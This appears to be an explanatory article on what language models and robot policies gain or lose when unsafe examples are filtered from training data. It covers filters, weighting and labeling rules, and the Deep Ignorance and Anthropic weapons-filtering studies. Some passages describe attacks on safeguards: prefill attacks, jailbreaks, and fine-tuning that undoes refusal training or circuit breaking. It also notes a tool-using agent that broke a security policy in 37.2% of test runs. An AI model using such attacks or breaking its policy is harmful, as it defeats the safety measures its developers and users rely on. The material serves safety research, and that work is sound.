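# What models lose when unsafe examples are filtered out of training data

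## What filtering removes and what a model might lose

Filtering means deleting examples from a training set before a model learns from them. Developers use it to remove spam and duplicates, among other things. Safety filtering removes unsafe examples, which are texts or recorded runs that show harmful content or behavior. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that common datasets contain toxic, abusive and even illegal material, and *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) classed between 2.1% and 4.1% of the web collections it examined as toxic.

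Filtering unsafe examples out of training data often makes a model safer, because a model imitates its data. But a model also uses that data to learn how to tell harmful material from harmless and how to recover from a bad situation. Deleting every example of harm may weaken both abilities.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict a large body of text. Given "Water boils at 100 degrees", for example, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts its parameters until "Celsius" becomes likely. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

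Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Given the question "How do I bake bread?", a base model may answer, or it may write three more questions, like those on a forum page. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers might train it on thousands of conversations in which an assistant explains how to bake bread and declines to explain how to build a bomb. Anthropic says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, on large and diverse datasets so that the model would acquire language, then did substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant.

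For robots, driving systems and software agents, a policy is the rule that determines the system's next action from its current state. A driving policy, for example, might use the car's speed and the gap to the car ahead to set the braking force. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run, such as a single drive from a garage to an office. Behavior cloning, a common way to learn from these recordings, trains the policy to copy the recorded actions. Filtering then means discarding trajectories, such as every drive that ended in a collision. A language model is also a policy if we treat the text so far as the state and the next word as the action.

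### How a filter works

A filter gives each document x a score s(x) and deletes x if s(x) is greater than a threshold t.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports and sorted their filters into eight kinds. Scores can come from something as crude as a word list. The best-studied list marks a sentence as toxic if it contains any listed word. Word lists take almost no compute to run, but they ignore context entirely. Classifiers take more compute. To build one, developers collect examples labeled harmful or harmless and train a small model to predict the label of a new document.

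*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how a team at Anthropic tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They trained a small language model as a classifier, ran it over the whole pretraining set, deleted every document that scored above a threshold, and replaced the deleted text from a larger pool to keep the set the same size. Then they pretrained one model on the filtered data and another on unfiltered data, both from scratch. At a threshold of 0.939, filtering reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's already small margin above chance. The researchers found no significant drop on their tests of harmless ability.

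Filters make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless document that the filter deletes, such as an article on suicide prevention that contains the word "self-harm". A false negative is a harmful document that gets through, such as a contemptuous paragraph about an ethnic group that uses no slur. Lowering the filter's threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and because harmful text is rare, the filter can delete many more harmless documents for each additional harmful one it catches. Suppose that 30,000 of a million documents are toxic, and that a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It deletes 27,000 toxic documents and 19,400 harmless ones. If a lower threshold raises those rates to 97% and 8%, the filter deletes another 2,100 toxic documents and another 58,200 harmless ones.

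Some tools use two thresholds to reduce this problem. The toxicity filter in *CuratorKIT* (2026), a software package for preparing post-training data, accepts a text if its highest toxicity score is below 0.1 and rejects it if that score is above 0.5. It can send texts that score in between to a language model for a second check. For clinical or legal text, *CuratorKIT* recommends raising the lower threshold to 0.2, since such text discusses sensitive subjects without being toxic.

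A classifier that scores well on labeled examples may still filter training data poorly. Chen and colleagues' most accurate classifier was a large model given written instructions, but when they added it as a second check, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous questions. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents they had used to test the classifiers.

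### Three targets

Discussions of "harmful data" run together three quite different things that a developer might want gone.

Offensive language is the oldest target. Researchers usually call it toxicity and identify it with an automatic classifier, most often Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. A second target is dangerous knowledge. A toxicity classifier would not flag a politely worded paper on how to make a virus more transmissible. A third is examples of bad conduct, such as a robot arm that swings into a person, an agent that deletes files it was supposed to back up, or a story in which an AI system deceives its operators. Here the harm is in the actions described, and the text may contain neither insults nor dangerous knowledge.

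Developers filter training data for unsafe language, dangerous knowledge and unwanted conduct. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google DeepMind filtered the pretraining data to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances" and removed examples with unsafe or toxic model outputs from the post-training data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company filtered the pretraining data of these two openly downloadable models for dangerous knowledge, especially hazardous biology, reusing filters from GPT-4o. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), on an agent model from the company Writer, describes how two language models jointly decide whether to keep, rewrite or remove each trajectory. Writer built these checks for quality, but they also keep looping and off-task behavior out of the training data. Chen and colleagues suggest going further and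 removing research papers that describe how an AI system could scheme or sabotage.

It is harder to say how much these filters remove. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under European law, mentions text "filtered for quality and safety" but gives no amounts. Stranisci and Hardmeier found a trend toward such generic descriptions. Their example is a sentence from an earlier Gemma report, and the newest Gemma report contains nearly the same sentence. Much filtering is probably light. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most language-model pretraining uses simple rules that block certain web addresses or explicit profanity and remove only a little harmful content.

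Evidence about filtering one kind of content does not carry over to another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when it covers a broad domain of knowledge than when it targets a narrow behavior. One plausible reason is that a model cannot easily reconstruct a laboratory protocol it has never read, but it can compose an insult or a reckless plan from ordinary words and ideas. Filtering has limits even for knowledge. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) had learned little about biological threats, but they could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would for a model with a search tool.

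### Four possible losses and how to measure them

The usual measure of whether filtering reduces offensive language comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from the web, cut each in half, and had models continue the first half 25 times. Perspective API scored each continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1. From these scores they calculated expected maximum toxicity, which is the score of the worst of the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts, and toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts with at least one continuation at 0.5 or above. GPT-2, a small early model, had a toxicity probability of 0.48 on harmless prompts, which fell to 0.23 after further pretraining on only non-toxic documents.

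These scores are only a proxy for human judgments of toxicity. When the researchers rated samples by hand, their ratings correlated with the classifier's at 0.83 on human text but only 0.65 on text from GPT-2. Classifiers of this type also overrate the toxicity of sentences that merely mention a minority. Jigsaw will end the scoring service on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call the service the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement, so researchers will struggle to compare new results with those from the past decade.

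A model that produces less toxic text may also have become worse at recognizing it. Recognition is separate from what the model writes, and researchers often test it with a probe. They feed the model harmful and harmless sentences, record its internal activations, and train a simple classifier on those activations to tell the two apart. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations encode the difference, whether or not the model uses it. *ToxiGen* (2022) provides more than 274,000 machine-written sentences about 13 minority groups that can be used in such tests. The set is balanced between benign sentences and toxic ones whose hostility is implied rather than stated, so a probe that can't distinguish them scores about 50%. Researchers also use ToxiGen sentences as prompts and score what the model writes next, which measures the toxicity of its output, not its ability to recognize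 toxicity.

Filtering may also make it harder for a developer to teach a model, in post-training, to refuse requests about a subject that pretraining left out. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites two studies in which less undesired content in pretraining made it harder to get correct refusals. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to obtain harmful output that succeed. In *DataShield* (2026), for instance, researchers deleted the riskiest 20% of examples from sets of ordinary instructions and fine-tuned models on the rest. One Llama 3 model's attack success rate on a set of harmful requests still rose from 12.75% before the fine-tuning to 60% after it.

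An attack success rate can mislead on its own, because a model that refuses every request gets the best possible score, zero. Reflection AI therefore reports both that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and that it complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

Recovery means returning to safe behavior after entering or starting in an unsafe state. A driving policy trained only on examples of cars in the middle of their lane has no example of what to do on the shoulder. Researchers measure recovery by cost, a running total of penalties (such as one point for each moment in contact with an obstacle), or by collision rate, the share of runs with a crash. Both measures depend on where the runs start. A policy might complete a thousand runs from a safe position without needing to recover, so a test of recovery has to start the car in an unsafe one.

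The equivalent test for a language model is a prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer ("Sure, here are the steps") and lets the model continue. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that this attack produced unsafe text from SafeLM, a model whose developers had both filtered and rewritten its pretraining data. The paper's examples show that clean data does not rule out such failures, but they don't measure how common the failures are. Reflection AI addresses the problem when post-training its model Beam. Some of the training conversations contain harmful earlier turns, and Beam learns only from the last turn, where the assistant recovers and refuses.

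The last possible loss is harmless knowledge removed along with the unsafe material. Researchers test for this by giving the filtered model ordinary exams, but the results depend heavily on which subjects the exams cover. Chen and colleagues found that over-aggressive filtering did damage mainly in chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to what they were deleting, so an average over all subjects could have hidden it. Filters with no safety purpose can also discard a large amount of useful text. Reflection AI calculated that a widely used set of quality rules would have removed 80–88% of the mathematical, scientific and programming web text it had selected for Beam, roughly 1.8 trillion tokens.

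Researchers disagree about what to do with unsafe examples. Some would remove them because, as the blog post for EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* argues, a model with no dangerous knowledge is unlikely to help an attacker even when all its refusals have failed. Others would keep them in pretraining and train the model how to respond later, because a model that represents harm clearly may be easier to steer away from it. Still others would keep them but label or rewrite them, so that the model learns about the harm while also learning that it is harmful.

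## Filtering, weighting and labeling as rules for training

Deleting an unsafe example, giving it less weight and putting a label on it are closely related operations, and one formula covers most of them. Suppose a developer has a set of recorded examples, each with a state s and the action a that followed. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σ w · log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action (for a language model, the next token), w is the weight of the example, and the sum runs over the whole set. The logarithm of a probability is at most zero and rises toward zero as the probability approaches 1. A policy therefore gets a higher total by making the recorded actions more likely, above all those with a large weight.

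For a policy that works like a lookup table, with a separate entry for each state, the solution gives each action a probability equal to its share of the total weight in that state. Suppose three drivers in the data braked at a yellow light and one accelerated. If all four examples have a weight of 1, the trained policy brakes 75% of the time. If the developer reduces the weight of the accelerating example to 0.1, the policy brakes 97% of the time (3 out of 3.1).

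### Weights of one and zero

Plain behavior cloning and ordinary pretraining give every example a weight of 1. Filtering changes some of those weights to 0. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) expresses text filtering as a sum in which a document that fails the filter contributes nothing.

Fine-tuning a language model only on its successful answers is filtered behavior cloning, although developers usually call it rejection sampling. The developer samples answers from a base model, keeps those that a verifier accepts, and trains on them with the ordinary loss (*Whatever Remains Must Be True*, 2025). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method as one of the most widely used and least documented in its field, and lists WebGPT and Llama 2 Chat among the models that relied on it. The method can also transfer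 skill from a large model to a small one. For *Marathoner* (2026), researchers had Kimi K3 attempt tens of thousands of tasks, discarded every run that failed any unit test, and fine-tuned a much smaller model on the remaining 40,820 runs.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, point out a mathematical reason why this works: fine-tuning on filtered data maximizes a lower bound on the expected reward, which is what reinforcement learning maximizes. Let μ(y) be the frequency of an answer y in the data before filtering, let π(y) be its probability under the new policy, and let R(y) be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The new policy's success rate is the average of R(y) · π(y)/μ(y) over the unfiltered data. Since x ≥ 1 + log x for any positive x, including the ratio π(y)/μ(y), the success rate is at least the average of R(y) ·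 [1 + log π(y) − log μ(y)]. Training changes only the log π(y) term, and the failures drop out because their R is 0, so raising the log-probability of the successes raises this lower bound.

The lower bound gets looser as the policy moves away from the data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) explains that, in practice, a policy with no failures to learn from stays close to the one that produced the data, and the developer has to collect new runs sooner. On hard problems there may also be few successes to keep.

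### Exponential weights

A developer can also keep every example and give the good ones more weight. *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) introduced this method for robot arms, whose joints can usually produce the same hand movement in many ways. Peters and Schaal wanted the arm to follow a path with little effort. Their algorithm turns each recorded motor command's reward into a weight and fits a regression to the weighted commands. The weights can't be negative, because the derivation treats them as probabilities. Peters and Schaal computed them with an exponential function and adjusted its steepness during training. On a simulated arm with three joints, the learned commands almost matched the mathematically optimal ones.

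Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, give the form that is now standard:

w = exp(R/β)

Here R is the return, the total reward from that point in the run onward, and β is a positive number called the temperature. With a very large β all the weights are close to 1, and the method becomes plain behavior cloning. With a small β a few of the best examples outweigh everything else.

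The exponential looks arbitrary, but it follows from a reasonable goal: get as much reward as possible while staying close to the data. Staying close is useful because the data contain no information about the results of actions that nobody tried. Peng and colleagues measure reward by the advantage A(s, a), which is the return after taking action a in state s minus the average return from that state. In a single state, the problem is to choose the probabilities π(a | s) that maximize

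Σ π(a | s) · A(s, a) − β · Σ π(a | s) · log[π(a | s)/μ(a | s)]

where both sums run over the possible actions and μ(a | s) is how often the data contain action a in state s. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and β is the price of moving away from the data. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(a | s) to zero, while keeping the probabilities' total at 1, gives

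π*(a | s) = μ(a | s) · exp(A(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The last step is to train a neural network to match π*. Minimizing the divergence between π* and the network's policy comes to the same thing as maximizing the sum of μ(a | s) · exp(A/β) · log π(a | s), apart from the constant Z(s), which Peng and colleagues drop. Since the recorded actions already occur with frequency μ, this is the original formula with w = exp(A/β).

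Advantage-weighted regression weights each action by the exponential of its advantage, which is its return minus the average return in that state. For a lookup table, using the advantage instead of the return makes no difference, because subtracting the same average from every return in a state multiplies all of that state's weights by the same factor and leaves their shares unchanged. In a network, states share parameters, so the subtraction changes how much each state counts. Return weighting favors easy states, where almost any action ends well, while advantage weighting favors good actions in states where most actions end badly. Peng and colleagues found that removing the average noticeably hurt performance. On a simulated running robot, their full method scored 9,136 and reward-weighted regression scored 1,400, though the full method also reused data from earlier rounds of training.

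Choosing β is difficult. Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, tested nine versions of the exponential weight on three simulated robots and found that a version's rank on one robot correlated little with its rank on another. Changing the weight from exp(3A) to exp(10A) reduced the score on a one-legged hopper from 3,622 to 26, yet the steeper weight was the best of the nine on a two-legged walker. For the rest of their experiments, they used a binary filter that kept only actions with a positive estimated advantage. But this filter discarded more than half of a typical dataset, and in some cases as much as 90%.

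Researchers often limit the weights to stop a few examples from dominating. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026), for example, caps them at 20 when training an agent to copy an unreliable teacher model. Weights can also determine how often each example is sampled. The winning online entry in a 2026 clothes-folding contest for robots, described in *Learning to Fold* (2026), loads each video frame with a probability proportional to its weight. On average this has the same effect as multiplying the loss, and it avoids processing frames that hardly count. Weighting by sampling is also close to filtering. If a model goes through its data only once, sampling some examples at a relative weight of 0.135 means deleting about 86% of them at random.

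### When a low weight has no effect

If weights can't be negative, training makes an unsafe action less likely only where the data also contain a better action for the same state. This is because an action's probability in the lookup table is its share of the total weight for that state. If the data contain only one action for a state, its share is 100% whether its weight is 50 or 0.001. If its weight is 0, that is the same as having no data for the state, and the formula doesn't determine what the policy does there.

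Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues (2021) proved in *Q-Value Weighted Regression* that if each state in the data has a single recorded action, advantage-weighted regression converges to a policy that copies those actions, good and bad alike. This condition is common in practice. A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, even at 32 by 32 pixels, because of pixel noise.

They demonstrated the problem with a simple game they invented, BitFlip. The player sees a row of N zeros and ones and flips one of them on each of five turns, gaining a point for turning a zero into a one and losing a point for the reverse. The best total is 5. Advantage-weighted regression began to do worse at N = 8, and with 20 to 30 bits, when positions hardly ever repeat, it struggled to flip even one zero. The researchers addressed this by training a second network to estimate the value of actions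 the player could have taken but didn't, which supplied the missing comparisons. The new method still did well at 30 bits.

Long passages of text rarely repeat, so a language model trained to convergence with a small positive weight on a threatening letter would still learn to complete that letter. Low weights do reduce imitation in practice, because training stops well before convergence and networks generalize across contexts. But the reduction depends partly on the network treating other, better passages as similar.

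### A corridor with an edge

A small example shows how much the deletion rule matters. A robot walks down a corridor with a drop along one side. In 90 of 100 recorded runs, it stays in the center and reaches the goal. In the other 10, it slips to the edge, and it then steers back and reaches the goal in 2 runs and falls in 8. Assume that a slick floor causes the slips, so any policy will reach the edge in 10% of its runs, and that at the edge the robot can only steer back or walk on and fall.

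A policy trained with plain behavior cloning copies what the robot did at the edge. It keeps walking 80% of the times it gets there, so it falls in 8% of all runs. If the developer deletes the 8 runs that ended in a fall, the only remaining examples at the edge are the 2 recoveries, so the new policy always steers back and never falls.

A more cautious developer might delete all 10 runs that touched the edge. Every remaining run is safe throughout, but the policy has no data for the edge. If the policy chooses its action there by coin flip, it falls in 5% of runs.

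Reward-weighted regression keeps every run and weights it by exp(R/β), where R is 1 for a run that reaches the goal and 0 for a fall. Each recovery then has a weight of exp(1/β) and each fall has a weight of 1, so the chance of a fall from the edge is 8/(8 + 2 · exp(1/β)).

| Rule | Weight of a recovery | Weight of a fall | Chance of falling once at the edge | Falls in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
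| Plain cloning | 1 | 1 | 80% | 8% |
| Delete runs that ended in a fall | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Delete runs that touched the edge | 0 | 0 | 50% (coin flip) | 5% |
| Reward-weighted, β = 1 | 2.72 | 1 | 59.5% | 5.95% |
| Reward-weighted, β = 0.25 | 54.6 | 1 | 6.8% | 0.7% |

The rule for deletion matters as much as the decision to delete. Depending on the rule, filtering for safety can produce the best policy in the table or one that falls about seven times as often as a policy trained on every run at β = 0.25. *Marathoner* used the first kind of rule. Its filter checks only the final result, so it keeps runs in which the agent makes a mistake, notices it and repairs it. A word list that deletes every page containing a slur is more like the second kind, because it removes pages on which a moderator answers the abuse along with the abusive pages.

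Advantage weighting gives the same percentages as reward weighting here, for the reason already given, but it would change which examples a network's training emphasizes. Reward weighting counts a recovery at the edge and an action in the center of a successful run equally. The average return is 0.2 at the edge and 0.92 in the center, so advantage weighting at β = 0.25 gives the recovery a weight of exp(0.8/0.25), or 24.5, and the action in the center exp(0.08/0.25), or 1.4.

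The result for the cautious developer depends on the slick floor. If the robot had walked to the edge by choice, a policy trained only on central runs would never go there, and deleting all 10 runs would also give 0%. Removing every example of danger is much safer when the policy controls whether it gets into danger. But a driving policy can't prevent another car from cutting in, and a language model can't control what a user types.

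The example also leaves out two problems. First, two recoveries are very few. If the robot steers back in 20% of its visits to the edge on average, there is an 11% chance (0.8^10) that ten visits include no recovery. Deleting the falls would then leave the edge without data too. Second, any recoveries may have worked by luck.

The second is that real policies generalize between states. A network trained only on central runs will still take some action at the edge. It may have learned small corrections from runs that strayed a little and steer back every time, or it may have learned to walk straight ahead and fall every time. The coin flip represents uncertainty about which it learned, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. Only experiments can determine the rate for a given kind of policy.

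### Labels

Conditional training leaves every weight at 1 and adds a label c, such as "good" or "bad", to the state in each example. The developer trains the policy to maximize the sum of log π(a | s, c), then always supplies the label "good" when using it. Korbak and colleagues do this for text by putting one of two markers in front of each sentence or line, depending on whether its score reaches a threshold. They found that this worked substantially better than marking whole documents.

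In the corridor, the label splits the edge into two states. The "good" state contains the 2 recoveries and the "bad" state contains the 8 falls, so a policy asked for "good" never falls. A lookup table would do no better with the labels than with the falls deleted. A network might, because both states train the same parameters, and the falls can improve its representation of the edge without the network imitating them when asked for "good". If the data contain no recoveries, the label doesn't help, because the policy has never seen "good" behavior at the edge.

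For robots, the label is often a number giving the return the policy should aim for. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that such policies can be unreliable when the target exceeds the best return in their data. One type of network matched the target up to about that point and then did much worse, especially when most of its data came from poor runs. Another type, which could learn to ignore the target, continued to perform well. They considered deleting the poor runs, but this would have removed most of the data, so part of their solution was to give the better runs more weight.

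### Negative weights

The remaining methods lower the probability of bad examples. With a weight of 0, the policy learns nothing from an example, and with a small positive weight, it still learns to imitate the example, but less strongly. With a negative weight, it learns to avoid the example.

A policy gradient, the basic method of reinforcement learning, gives each sampled action a weight of R − b, where b is a number called the baseline. If R is 1 for a safe run and 0 for a fall, a baseline of 0 gives the same weights as filtered behavior cloning. A baseline of 0.5 gives safe runs a weight of +0.5 and falls a weight of −0.5, so training also makes the actions that led to falls less likely. Textbooks present the baseline as a way to reduce noise. Le Roux and colleagues found that when a model trains on old data, the baseline also sets the balance between good and bad examples.

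Negative weights can work even when the data contains no better action. If all 10 robots at the edge had fallen, no set of non-negative weights could teach the policy to steer back, but penalizing the action of walking forward would, because steering back is the only alternative. When there are thousands of possible actions, it is less clear which ones become more likely. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked this out for language models in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. When training penalizes a token, the scores of the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities. If the penalized token had a probability of 0.5 and two others had 0.4 and 0.1, the score of the 0.4 token would rise four times as much as that of the 0.1 token.

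Penalizing an answer therefore makes the model more likely to give whichever answer was already its next most likely. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics problems using only its wrong answers, and it reached 94.0% on the test set. A standard method that used both right and wrong answers reached 93.9%, while training on only the right answers did not improve the model. But Qwen3-4B was already fairly good at mathematics. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the comparison on tasks where models started out weak and found that training on only the right answers worked better. If the same holds for conduct, penalizing reckless actions will help most in a model that already has some tendency to choose the safe alternative.

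Penalizing bad examples can also ruin a model. As a probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so a policy can keep increasing its training objective by making one bad example less and less likely. Le Roux and colleagues show that this eventually causes degenerate behavior when the examples come from a fixed dataset. The risk is smaller when the model generates its own examples, because it soon stops producing the penalized ones. Their method imitates that effect by shrinking the penalty on a bad example as the model becomes less likely to produce it. Unlikelihood training, one of the objectives that Korbak and colleagues compare, avoids the problem by maximizing log(1 − π) for a bad token with probability π, because that value can't rise above zero.

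Preference losses compare two examples. The best known, direct preference optimization, takes a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋ and maximizes

log σ(β · log[π(y₊)/μ(y₊)] − β · log[π(y₋)/μ(y₋)])

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, μ is the model before this training, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts to changes from μ. Only the gap between the two answers matters, so, as Le Roux and colleagues note, the objective can improve while the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose both answers start at a probability of 10%, and training moves the preferred one to 8% and the rejected one to 1%. The objective has improved, but 11 percentage points have gone to answers that nobody rated.

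A bad example may contain good steps. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that some correct answers gained little probability in training, or lost some, mostly on questions where the wrong answers were partly right. Penalizing a whole answer also makes its correct steps less likely, so the researchers penalized only selected tokens. Similarly, when a robot falls, most of the run before the fall was good walking.

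Despite these difficulties, bad examples can be very useful for training a model on what to avoid. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, trained a tool-using agent on its own runs, some of which broke a written security policy. Before this training, the agent broke the policy in 37.2% of test runs. Training on only the successful, compliant runs reduced this to 28.8%, and further training with the violating runs as rejected examples reduced it to 10.3%.

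## The case for removing unsafe examples

Training on unsafe examples can teach a model what to avoid, but it also teaches the model what the examples contain, which someone may later extract. People who favor removing the examples see this as the main problem. They argue that a model imitates its training data, that post-training hides an unwanted capability without removing it, and that neither prompts nor a small amount of fine-tuning can draw out something the model never learned.

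### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

If a base model was trained on detailed papers about growing a dangerous virus, refusal training teaches it to decline questions on the subject, but the facts stay in its parameters, and an attacker only has to get past the refusals. *Deep Ignorance* opens with a passage by Jain and colleagues (2023), who describe fine-tuning as adding a "wrapper" around the model's capabilities and say that further fine-tuning on a related task quickly revives those capabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, gives this fragility as a reason to filter out dangerous material before training.

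The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen prompts and answers and fix weaknesses after they are found, but it can't do either for a copy on someone else's computer. *Deep Ignorance* reports that attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one update of the parameters on a small batch of text). According to the project's blog post, "eliminating concerning data from pretraining should be the first step".

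A developer can also try to remove knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning often recovers the suppressed information and that filtering resists it better, although good labels for filtering are hard to get at scale. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, on joint research with AE Studio, reports that a small amount of fine-tuning on malicious data easily restored what an unlearning method had suppressed, while a model trained on filtered data resisted this fine-tuning.

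A third model in that comparison resisted about as well as the filtered one, even though it trained on all the sensitive text. It had a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject, such as virology. When training reached a virology text, the researchers froze the rest of the network so that only the virology group could learn from it, and after training they deleted that group. So durability seems to come from keeping knowledge out of the released parameters, and deleting the examples is only one way to do that. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a developer that wants to offer virology only to vetted laboratories would have to train two models.

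### *Deep Ignorance*

In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and their colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested the argument by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every model on 550 billion tokens with the same settings and varied only the filtering. EleutherAI's Stella Biderman told Fortune (2025) that such experiments are rare in public research because they are slow and expensive.

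The researchers targeted what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, meaning facts about pathogens and laboratory methods that are fairly harmless in themselves but that someone would need before attempting anything dangerous. They measured it with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam written by specialists, with four options per question.

Their filter had two stages. For the first, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the proxy subjects to build a list of about 6,000. Any document with fewer than two of these terms passed. This simple text search took little compute and cleared about 90% of more than 400 million documents. For the second stage, the researchers trained a small classifier on 198,184 labeled documents to separate proxy material from ordinary biology and other text. The whole pipeline used less than 1% of the compute used to train the model.

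They built two filtered datasets. The "strong" filter deleted every document the word search flagged, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main pretraining phase and 9.36% in the final 50 billion tokens, which contained more instructional and specialist text. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final one, where it removed 4.96%.

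A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer, against 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore kept only the 868 questions that three other models had failed to guess from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the choices side by side, and they check which answer it gives the highest probability.

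The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, filtering lowered the score slightly less than circuit breaking, a post-training defense that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes dangerous text.

Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability. The researchers tested 53 academic subjects outside biology, everyday physical reasoning, and the ability to complete passages sensibly. Only the strong filter caused any loss, and it was a slight one on the academic questions. The researchers had expected more damage from deleting almost a tenth of the data, and they came to think that developers more often filter too little than too much.

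The researchers then attacked the models, mainly by fine-tuning each one on the papers the exam questions came from, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. All scores rose, but the filtered models still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered one. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little of this training.

The researchers also attacked the models by fine-tuning them on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. This undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Unrelated text can't teach a model about viruses, so the circuit-broken models must still have had that knowledge in their parameters.

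Ten thousand steps is over ten times what the post-training defenses withstood. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so lack of computing power won't stop many attackers. The researchers rely more on the scarcity of good data. The WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000 to make, and collecting truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise. The researchers don't expect filtering to withstand an unlimited supply of such material.

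The researchers also tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had Claude rewrite the biology papers with errors, then mixed the results into the last phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the exam scores of filtered models. The researchers suspect that text that resembled biology helped the models guess.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that missing knowledge explains the slow relearning. They made a numerical change to the same filtered model that took little compute and did not change its outputs, and the model then relearned about as fast as the unfiltered one. After 293 steps, accuracy on the training questions was 58.5% for the original filtered model, 69.3% for the altered one and 68.9% for the unfiltered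 one. On held-out questions, the altered model still scored lower than the unfiltered one, 54.0% against 60.0%, but the gap was about as large as the variation between runs.

This attack was much shorter than the original. It weakens the argument that slow relearning means the knowledge was missing, though it doesn't show that the filtered model knew the facts before the attack began. A developer who wants to promise that a filtered model will resist fine-tuning needs to test it against attackers who prepare the model first.

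### The 33% reduction at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about weapons data, but with a much smaller effect. Their summary reports a 33% reduction in harmful capability, but that figure is relative to how far the unfiltered model scored above guessing. The drop is about 9% of that model's total score on the hazardous questions.

Filtering left two-thirds of that small margin. In *Deep Ignorance*, it lowered a model's score on the public exam from about 50% to close to chance. The two teams used different subjects, models and filters, so it's hard to say which difference mattered most. One likely reason for the larger drop is that O'Brien and his colleagues deliberately deleted some safe text so that they would miss little unsafe text.

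The Anthropic team had no labeled documents for comparing classifiers, so they had Claude write some. The harmless documents were its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones were answers to weapons-related questions from a version that did not refuse. The classifier they chose scored 0.94, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. A much larger model scored 0.96 but would have cost too much to run on the whole corpus. Another candidate used a "canary" model trained on weapons text. If the canary predicted a document much better than an ordinary model did, the document probably contained similar material.

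Chen and colleagues prefer deleting harmful text to labeling it because a model trained on labeled text still acquires the knowledge, which a jailbreak might elicit. But they did not fine-tune their filtered model on harmful data, so their experiment supports only the claim that filtering reduces knowledge. They leave the durability of this reduction to later work.

### Knowledge supplied at use

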